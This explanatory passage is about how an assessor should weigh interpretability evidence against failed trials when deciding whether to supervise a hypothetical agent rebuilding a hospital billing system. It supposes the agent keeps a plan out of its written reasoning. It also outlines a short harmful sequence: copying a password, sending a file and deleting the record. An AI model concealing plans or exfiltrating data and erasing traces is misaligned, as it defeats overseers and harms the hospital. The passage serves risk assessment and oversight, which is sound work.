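Suppose a developer wants an agent to rebuild a hospital's billing system over two weeks without supervision. The agent fails all ten trials on a similar project, but researchers find that its hidden states represent an action four steps ahead. When they replace that representation with one for a different action, the agent takes the new action and changes the three steps before it to prepare. None of this appears in its written reasoning.

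Even without the internal result, the failures leave the agent's true success rate very uncertain. If the ten trials were independent, it could still be as high as about 26%. The table shows what an assessor would conclude under each rule.

| Rule | Can it finish the project? | Could it follow an unwritten plan? | Assessor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by behavior | Probably not | No sign of it | Treat the agent as low risk and retest later |
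| Internal evidence can only raise an estimate | Possibly | Yes, over a few steps | Add safeguards against both risks |
| Count only causal tests | Possibly | Yes, over a few steps | Add safeguards, but only because the plan passed an intervention |
| Let the question decide | Probably not yet | Yes, over a few steps | Retest its ability and stop relying on written reasoning alone |

The choice of rule can change the decision. Suppose extra supervision would cost $200,000 and successful sabotage would cost $20 million. The assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent has a harmful goal. Before seeing the internal result, she thinks an agent with such a goal would have a 20% chance of succeeding unnoticed. The expected loss is $80,000, so the supervision isn't worth its cost.

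If the interventions lead her to raise the probability from 20% to 70%, the expected loss rises to $280,000 and she should pay for the supervision. An assessor who went only by behavior would keep the 20% and let the agent work alone. These numbers are invented, but an internal finding can change the decision in this way even when the agent has never completed the project.

The best estimate to use here depends on the risk being assessed. If the question is whether the agent can complete two weeks of work, a four-step plan shouldn't outweigh ten failures, because it is far too short for the task. But four steps might be enough to copy a password, open a connection, send a file and delete the record. The agent's failure to rebuild a billing system therefore offers little reassurance if a much shorter sequence could do serious harm.

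The assessor should also find out why the agent failed. If better notes or a few worked examples let it pass six trials out of ten, the first tests underestimated it. If it still fails because it keeps losing track of its files, her estimate of its ability on long projects should stay low. In both cases, there is still evidence that it can follow a short unwritten plan, and still a reason to supervise it.

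Now suppose the agent finishes all ten projects, but the interventions reveal no plan beyond the next few tokens. Under any of the four rules, the assessor should conclude that the agent can do the work. If the researchers had already shown that their method reliably finds known plans in the same model, she could reasonably lower her estimate of the risk that the agent could hide a plan. Otherwise, she should keep the supervision in place.
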